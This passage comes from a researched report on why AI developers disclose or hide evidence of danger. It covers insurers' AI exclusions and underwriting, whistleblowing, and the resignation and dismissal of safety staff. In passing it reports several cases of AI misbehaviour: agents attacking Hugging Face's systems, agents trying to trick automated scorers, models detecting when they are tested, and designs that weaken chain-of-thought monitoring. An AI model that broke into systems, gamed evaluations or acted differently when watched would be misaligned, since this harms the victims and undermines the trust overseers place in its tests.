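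Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic add a "Public Risk Statement" on harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers, whether or not that harm matters to investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the public's, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. The statement would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The statement would be voluntary, however, and directors and banks would not face the liability for omissions that makes a prospectus worth reading.

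## Insurers: AI exclusions and what underwriters ask to see

An insurer that covers harm caused by an AI system has a stronger reason than most shareholders to want evidence of danger. It can demand that evidence before selling a policy, and it can refuse to sell. In late 2026, however, many insurers were preparing to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, and the few that covered AI risks sold far less coverage than a frontier developer might need.

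### How an insurer could obtain the evidence

California law requires an insurance applicant to disclose every material fact it knows that the insurer cannot find out for itself. If the applicant leaves out such a fact, even unintentionally, the insurer can cancel the policy as though it had never existed. In England, the Insurance Act 2015 also requires a business to disclose what a reasonable search of its own information would have revealed. A developer could not excuse leaving out a near miss by saying that its safety team knew about it but the staff who bought the insurance did not. Neither law requires an applicant to run new tests.

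That gap is one reason for underwriting, the insurer's assessment of a risk before it sets a price or refuses cover. The underwriter can question staff, read internal reports or have someone test the system. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit of the technology. A bad result can lead to a higher premium, a condition such as human approval for risky actions, or a refusal.

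Developers can also disclose evidence to an insurer after buying a policy. Many liability policies cover claims made during the policy year and let the policyholder report an event that might lead to a claim later. If a developer reports a near miss promptly, this year's policy will usually cover a later lawsuit over it, but if the developer waits, next year's insurer will probably exclude the event. Few other arrangements give a company a financial reason to tell an outsider about an incident that hurt nobody.

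A developer's incentive to tell its insurer about a bad test result depends on how likely the insurer is to discover concealment. As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy pays $50 million and the insurer sees a 2% chance of a claim in an ordinary year. Leaving out profit and expenses, it charges $1 million. If it knew about the bad result, it would put the chance at 8% and charge $4 million, so hiding the result saves the developer $3 million. But if the insurer discovers the concealment after a claim, it can refuse to pay. The developer's expected loss from this is $4 million (8% of $50 million) times the chance of discovery, so disclosing the result saves money only if that chance is above 75%.

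Insurers may well reach that figure, because an insurer facing a $50 million claim has a strong reason to look for concealment, and policies usually require the policyholder to cooperate. But the more dangerous the result, the more likely discovery must be to deter the developer from hiding it. If the result would have raised the chance of a claim to 20%, the developer gains by hiding it unless discovery is at least 90% likely.

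### Private evidence and how it becomes public

These disclosures are private. An insurer has no general duty to publish what an applicant tells it, and it has a commercial reason to keep good data from competitors. The public might learn that a developer has a policy but not what it had to disclose to get one.

A dispute over a claim can make public what a company told its insurer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. After a ransomware attack on the manufacturer, Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of a password). The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, but by then the alleged misstatement was in a public court file. Other lawsuits can also bring out insurance documents. In federal cases, a defendant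 must give the plaintiff any liability policy that might pay the judgment, although the plaintiff has to seek the insurance application separately.

Insurance could also lower the cost of public disclosure. In the earlier example of a $200 million danger, disclosure saved the developer money only if the chance of the danger being exposed anyway was above 40%. If an insurer paid $50 million of the losses of a developer that disclosed the danger, and nothing to one that hid it, that threshold would fall to 30%.

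Many liability policies forbid the policyholder to admit liability without the insurer's consent. This pushes a developer to stay silent or dispute liability in public, even if it has been candid with the insurer. The University of Michigan hospitals apologised for errors and offered compensation, but they had their own insurance company, so no outside insurer could object.

### The exclusions insurers have filed

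General liability insurance, which most businesses hold, covers injury and damage they cause to others. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state records that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for these policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The count probably includes many near-identical forms, because insurers file separately in each state.

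Many of the filings use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the insurance industry. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes Verisk's three optional exclusions.

| Form | Part of the policy | Losses it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) |
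| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Filing a form only gives an insurer permission to use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that wider use will probably follow the filings soon, but that nobody will know how common the exclusions are until businesses renew their policies. AIG, one of the insurers that can use the forms, told the Journal that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Verisk is considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents.

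Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriters evidence about AI risks, told Hinton (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026) that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She may be right about the filings, but Bloomberg Law reports that insurers have so far applied few of the exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted, according to Hindustan Times.

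Most AI cover is still "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. Aon, another broker, puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category. Silent cover leads businesses to disclose little evidence, because an insurer that has not thought about AI does not ask about it. Exclusions lead to even less disclosure, because they remove the insurer's financial reason to ask and apply equally to businesses that test their systems carefully and those that never test them.

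Exclusions in ordinary businesses' policies could still affect developers indirectly. A business that has lost its AI cover may ask its AI supplier to promise compensation, and may want more proof of safety before it buys. Anthropic already bears some of this risk. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses without a fixed limit.

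### Would ordinary insurance pay for the Hugging Face attack?

*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, analyses how ordinary insurance policies might apply to the attack. Hugging Face's position is the simpler one because a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems whether a person or software is responsible, and few cyber insurers have adopted AI exclusions that would apply.

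A developer in OpenAI's position would have a harder time claiming on its insurance. Its cyber policy might pay for harm to outsiders only if the policy covers "system failure" and the attack meets its definition of that term. Its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a wrongful act by the company. Stewarts doubts that showing an agent had "gone rogue" would be enough without proof that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack.

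Insurers and developers are likely to have two other disputes. The first is over intent. Many policies exclude harm that the policyholder causes intentionally, and there is no settled rule on whether an agent's apparently deliberate attack counts as the company's intention. The second is over whether thousands of actions by agents are one event or many. If they are many, the developer may have to pay a separate deductible (the first part of each loss) for each one.

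To settle these questions, an insurer would need to know what instructions the agents had, which alarms staff received and who decided to continue the test. METR and Redwood's August review did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so an insurer investigating a large claim might see more than the outside reviewers did. Wanting to pay less would motivate the insurer to investigate, but would also make it a poor source of public information.

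### What the specialists sell and test

A few insurers do cover AI risks explicitly. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Two younger specialists, the British company Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), have ties to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share large risks. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic.

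AIUC promotes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To earn a certificate, a company must show that it has the required controls and let outside testers attack its agent. The testers check whether the agent resists manipulation, produces harmful or off-topic answers, invents facts or misuses its software tools. The company has to repeat the tests every quarter. The public can learn from a certificate that an agent passed, but not what the testers found. AIUC also gains from selling insurance to the companies it certifies, so it has reasons to keep the standard both achievable and strict.

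*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests matter so much to these insurers. The report brings together staff from AIUC, large insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but the length of task that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. The report proposes using test scores instead.

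Simulations can help insurers price frequent errors, but 10,000 of them are too few to price a rare disaster. Suppose an agent makes 20 serious mistakes in 10,000 simulated requests, each mistake costs $5,000, and a business expects a million requests a year. The expected loss is $10 million, and halving the error rate would justify a premium about $5 million lower, which gives the business a reason to test, fix and report. But if the same 10,000 simulations produce no break-ins, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or 300 break-ins a year.

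An underwriter that relies on automatic scoring could also base its price on corrupted results if agents trick the scorer, as many tried to do in the Hugging Face attack.

Policies can also exclude the systems that worry outsiders most. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, and a developer might never declare such a model to an insurer. The black-box exclusion could apply to almost any frontier model, because Anthropic itself says that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

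### Cover measured against possible losses

In a passage of its prospectus quoted by CBS News, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Its insurance has already failed to fully cover one large loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

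Developers are rich enough to cover many losses themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion before the share sale.

| Item | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit for AI errors | Up to $50 million | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | Sellers |
| AI cover one business might buy by 2030, if insurers cooperate | Billions | Trout and colleagues |
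| Anthropic's money on hand | $131 billion | thezvi |
| Possible liabilities of the biggest AI companies | Tens to hundreds of billions | Hindustan Times |

The last figure comes from specialist AI insurers who want to sell more cover, so it may be an overestimate. Even at the low end, it is hundreds of times Munich Re's limit. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

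A $50 million policy is worth about 0.04% of Anthropic's $131 billion, so losing it would hardly hurt the company. A frontier developer would buy one mainly to show regulators and investors that an outside insurer has examined the risk and put money behind its judgement. But the developer can choose the insurer, and they can't see how thorough the examination was.

Insurance for directors and officers may have more effect, because it protects executives from paying claims personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, pointed out that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the White House accord. An executive who reads such a report therefore has a personal reason to fix the problem and tell the insurer, but may also prefer that staff not write such reports.

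### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Insurers have made some technologies safer. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and it went on to test and certify products. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on malpractice claims and turned it into guidance that helped reduce deaths sharply.

Insurance can also make people careless because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. Trout works for AIUC but says the company did not fund the research. He lists insurers' main tools as deductibles, premiums that reflect each customer's risk, monitoring, safety conditions and refusal to pay when a customer breaks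 the terms. He also acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information.

His argument is strongest for catastrophes that hit people who are not customers. Buyers avoid a faulty product, so its maker already loses some sales. But Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by choosing a different chatbot. A developer also has little financial reason to worry about losses larger than it can pay. If a developer with $131 billion in assets caused $1 trillion of damage, it would bear at most 13% of the cost.

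An insurer would correct this only if it had to pay much of the remaining loss. If its coverage is limited to $50 million, it loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a $1 trillion one, so it has no reason to spend money studying what separates the two. Trout accepts that the market is unlikely to solve this without government intervention.

Trout and colleagues advocate AI insurance, but they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier, at least for now. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one fault could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. The exclusion is sensible for insurers, but the insurers of these businesses would then stop asking about the most important defects in frontier models.

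### The experience of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have faced similar problems for more than two decades. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that these insurers mostly failed to make their customers safer. At first they lacked data. State laws forced companies to report breaches of personal information, but most other attacks stayed secret, so early cyber policies covered little except data breaches. Insurers later had claims data, but it did not help them foresee the wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, after which they doubled or tripled many premiums.

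Cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires about measures such as encryption, but the answers often don't show how well a company has implemented them. Underwriters who ask for more detail risk losing the customer to a less demanding competitor. Most therefore set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security, or discloses more about it, may not pay less.

After an attack, cyber insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation, and these lawyers sometimes discourage written findings. Involving lawyers does not always keep a report out of court. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, partly because the bank had shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The ruling gives companies that want to keep such reports private a reason to show them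 to fewer people.

Schwarcz and Wolff explain that, because of the lawyers' caution, insurers' own claims records may not show which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded. The insurer saves money on one lawsuit but loses information that would help it prevent the next attack or price the risk of one, and other companies lose that information too. An insurer of AI developers would face the same choice after a break-in, with far more money at stake in each case.

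There are reasons to expect AI insurers to do better than cyber insurers. They would have only a handful of frontier developers to examine, compared with the millions of businesses that might buy cyber cover, so they could spend weeks testing at each. They can also test an AI system directly, whereas cyber insurers have to guess what human attackers will try next. But there is little sign yet that AI underwriters are asking hard questions. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

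### Remedies

Some proposals are mainly meant to help AI spread. For example, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures that would make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake". Such proposals might also produce more evidence of danger, and how much depends on their design.

**Incident databases.** Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool public reports with their customers' private records. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up an anonymous, voluntary database modelled on NASA's aviation system. Insurers could demand a structured technical report before paying a major claim, which would counter the lawyers' advice to write nothing down. The weak point is that companies will contribute less if plaintiffs can obtain the records.

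Schwarcz and Wolff put more weight on compulsory reporting and praise SB 53 for requiring transparency rather than imposing liability. The history of cyber insurance, as they read it, supports this view, since cover developed first where reporting was compulsory. But SB 53's anonymised summaries contain too little detail for an underwriter to compare developers or see which safeguard failed. A version that gave insurers the details in confidence would help more.

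**Mandatory cover.** A law could require frontier developers to buy insurance, so that they couldn't avoid an underwriter's questions by going uninsured. Trout warns against a broad requirement with low coverage limits, which would mostly pay for routine claims. He prefers one aimed at catastrophes and a few major developers, with a single specialised insurer providing the cover. He would bar pure captives (insurers that a business owns and uses only to insure itself) because the developer's own company would then be asking the questions.

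Ideally the specialised insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it covers. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters and so would want to know about their near misses. American nuclear operators already own a similar mutual, which insures their plants and takes account of an industry body's safety inspections when it sets premiums. The inspection reports are confidential, so almost none of the extensive evidence disclosed under this model reaches the public. AI developers would also be reluctant to show their methods to an insurer that their rivals partly own.

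After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, and in 2002 Congress created a programme to share their losses from future attacks. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar government backstop for the largest AI disasters, since a sudden withdrawal of cover could turn $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost output. A backstop would keep insurers in the market, but it would also remove the part of the risk that gives them most reason to investigate, unless the government made testing and reporting a condition of its help. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, so nobody can use its price to judge which risks are worse.

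*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a solution to the pricing problem. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a survey asking experts, including the developers themselves, how likely various disasters are. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If respondents expected 20% to call a disaster likely and 35% did, that answer would score the logarithm of 35/20, or about 0.56. The opposite answer, expected from 80% and given by 65%, would score about −0.21. People tend to think their own view is more common than others realise, so each expects to score best by stating it honestly.

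A developer would still want to understate the danger, because it pays the fee. Trout would mainly address this by ignoring a developer's own estimates when calculating its fee. The developer would then gain nothing by lying about itself, but would still have a reason to exaggerate dangers that would raise its rivals' fees. The method also depends on most respondents expecting the others to be honest, and Trout accepts that it needs more testing. It would suit a secretive company, which could report how dangerous it thinks a system is without revealing trade secrets or security details. That is a drawback for everyone else, because a developer could warn the government of a disaster without handing over the test result behind its warning.

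## Safety staff: the July 2026 letter, resignations and retention

Safety staff run the tests and read the logs, so they already have the evidence of danger that insurers must ask a developer for. They are also costly to replace, rivals want to hire them, and they can speak more freely after they leave. All this gives them some power over what their employer admits. In 2026 many of them used this power, mostly to publish opinions about the danger and seldom evidence of it.

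The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of using such power in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could easily leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can keep them long enough for their complaints to work.

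### What it takes to keep a secret from getting out

In the earlier example of a $200 million danger, disclosure saves the company money once the chance of exposure passes 40%. Suppose each employee who knows about the danger has a 5% chance of telling outsiders, whatever the others do. If nine employees know, the chance that at least one talks is 37%. If ten know, it is just over 40%, so the company saves money by disclosing. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of talking to 2%, 25 people could know and the company would still be better off hiding the danger. A developer can therefore keep a danger secret by telling fewer people or by making those who know afraid to talk.

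Staff can also raise S, the penalty for hiding the danger. If 20 researchers would resign when a cover-up came out, and each cost $5 million to replace, S would rise from $300 million to $400 million and the threshold would fall to 33%. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies do worry that staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He gives no figures, and the public evidence on retention is thin.

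### *Pacing the Frontier*

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

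The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later put the total at 1,386. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Her guess implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, but the true share depends on how many Google and Meta employees one counts.

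The 20 signatories whom the letter's website displays first include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the letter was not a staff protest against management. Eight of the 20 work for Anthropic, four for Google, four for OpenAI or its foundation, three for Meta and one for Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

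Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the idea. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "glad to see broad agreement" and reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. The two companies gave up little by endorsing the idea, because the signatories had asked a government to act and nothing of their employers. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI said a slowdown might be needed "at some point in the future".

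The letter contains no test result, incident report or internal document. The closest thing to evidence is in the personal comments, of which there were 76 a day after publication. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cited CyberGym and ExploitGym, two benchmarks on which AI agents have found and exploited real software flaws. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, but he didn't say which results he meant.

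It would have been hard to make the letter more specific and still get more than a thousand signatures. Employees cannot publish confidential results without risking their jobs, and every added claim would have lost some signatories. Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed partly because the letter left out the full scope of the threat. The signatories still disagreed about the request itself. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

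Outsiders can learn from the signatures what many people who work with unreleased models expect. But the signatures are weaker evidence of danger than their number suggests, because that expectation also makes the companies' products look impressive. None of the signatories had to admit that their employer's safeguards had failed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the letter mainly for creating "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That could make later criticism safer, since employees now know how many colleagues share their worry.

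### Two resignations and what they revealed

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company "is acting responsibly". He accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp how much is at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no one else to do it.

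Most of this was also opinion. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared this would happen under pressure. He also described models that can detect when someone is testing them, a behavior developers had already reported in system cards.

People took Coxon seriously partly because of what he gave up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any shares vest (become theirs to keep), and that Coxon left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could gain from bad news about Anthropic. But he had criticised OpenAI too, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that he later pledged to donate his equity.

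Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and colleagues who had stayed responded publicly. Evan Hubinger gave his public estimate of the risk of extinction in a reply to Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon's exit made the remaining critics more outspoken, at least for a while, whereas Hirschman worried that exit would drain an organisation of its critics. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, but they attribute it partly to the chief executives who called for a slowdown that week.

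David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and led the drafting of the company's current framework for handling dangerous capabilities. In an essay excerpted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, a claim OpenAI could easily refute if it were false.

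Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". This is the clearest case of a resignation leading someone inside a developer to acknowledge a weakness, although Achiam was speaking for himself. However, Robinson did not publish any unreleased test results. Former employees can give their judgement of a company, but confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law usually cover the documents it is based on.

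### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

OpenAI used to impose a stricter condition on departing staff, asking them to promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released former staff from the promise. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI.

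Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. California granted part of this in SB 53. Since January 2026 the law has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. To be protected, they must report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not protect an employee who takes the same evidence to a newspaper or to an outside reviewer such as METR.

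### Staff who lost their jobs

Devin Kim joined xAI, the developer of Grok, in 2024 and lost his job in September 2025. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposed safety measures and fired him just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, and neither is known to have answered his claims publicly since.

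Kim's complaint is more specific than the open letter. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports his allegations that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performs poorly, and that Ba tried to avoid an audit required by EU rules by misrepresenting figures for a coding model. Kim says Elon Musk wanted safety testing and had to intervene. These are one side's claims, but they show how a dismissal can backfire, because someone who has already lost the job has less to fear. California law also generally protects statements in a court complaint from defamation suits. Kim filed three days before SpaceX's planned share offering, when the company had most reason to dislike the publicity. He now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the same risks.

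SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, so an engineer who reports a danger that involves no violation has a weaker case. This may be why so much of Kim's complaint is about the "unlawful acts" that Grok would commit.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is harder to judge. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had objected to new model designs that could make AI systems harder to monitor. Overseers often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) explains that OpenAI had changed its models so that they could think for longer before writing each part of that reasoning, which may leave less of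 the reasoning visible.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the firings. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear. A week later, the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

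The researchers say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled, and that the reasons it gave them in person differed. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face attack, and he says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Balesni says it accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

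In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It may have had a legitimate reason for the firings, since model designs are among the most valuable secrets in the industry. Anthropic also barred its staff from discussing them with METR when it gave METR's reviewers wide access to the company. But OpenAI would also deny retaliation if it had retaliated, as Understanding AI observes, so its remaining employees can't learn much from the denial.

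The chance of exposure depends more on what those employees believe than on which account is true. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). If staff agree with her, they will be less willing to speak even to reviewers the company has invited in. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It has not done so so far, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. The dismissals gave the dispute over monitoring far more publicity than it had before.

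### Who stays, who moves and why

The best-known retention figures come from the 2025 *State of Talent Report* by SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers using professional profiles and other sources. The report found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

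These numbers fit the idea that a developer seen as careful keeps its staff, but they do not show that safety was the reason. SignalFire's explanation includes Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives researchers and the popularity of its models with developers. A small, fast-growing company also tends to hire more people from a larger rival than it loses to it. DeepMind's retention was almost as good as Anthropic's, and the figures predate the 2026 break-ins. Pay clearly affects where people work as well. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Shengjia Zhao, who later signed *Pacing the Frontier* as Meta AI's chief scientist, was among those who left OpenAI for Meta.

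Share awards discourage employees from resigning, because they would give up any unvested shares, and from publishing bad news, because doing so may reduce the value of their vested shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 makes resigning easier for long-serving staff, who will be able to sell vested shares once any temporary restrictions end. Newer staff can now check the daily market value of the unvested shares they would lose by resigning.

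Loyalty can weaken dissent. Many safety researchers stay because they think their employer would be less careful without them, or that whoever replaced them would be less careful. Hirschman described this danger in writing about American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could expect and therefore discount. OpenAI says that "spirited and highly critical" safety debates happen there every day. This may well be true, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the critics win.

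When critics leave, the company may face less pressure from inside. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety staff are willing to object openly. If half of those 20 leave in a year, along with a tenth of the others, the share willing to object falls from 20% to 12%. OpenAI may have gone through something similar in 2024. Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated in an August interview with Fortune that about half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had left, reducing the group from around 30 people to about 16. OpenAI also had other safety teams.

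The people who replace departing safety staff may be just as worried, and a company can lose staff for years and still have employees who speak out. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers had quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. Hundreds of their colleagues still signed the July letter.

### How often employees expose corporate fraud

No one has measured how often AI staff reveal what their employers hide, but economists have studied the same question for corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and credited employees with exposing 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

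In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower lost their job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties. Money made employees more likely to speak up. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers. This applies especially to health care, because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

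The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers AI staff no such reward, and they would qualify for the SEC's only if hiding the danger also broke securities law. A researcher who reported a near miss that investors would not care about would get nothing.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. They used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors and drew unusual scrutiny to their old accounts. If those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden. The comparison suggested that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud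 in a given year. The hidden share could be larger, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some cases.

The summer of 2026 was a little like Andersen's collapse, because the Hugging Face attack drew scrutiny to every frontier developer and older break-ins then came to light. A detection rate of one-third may be too low for such break-ins, since the victims have their own records. That rate is probably too high for internal test results and near misses. Fraud is often discovered when the money runs short, but a near miss may leave no trace except a log that a few employees have read.

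## Anthropic's published test failures as a way to stand out

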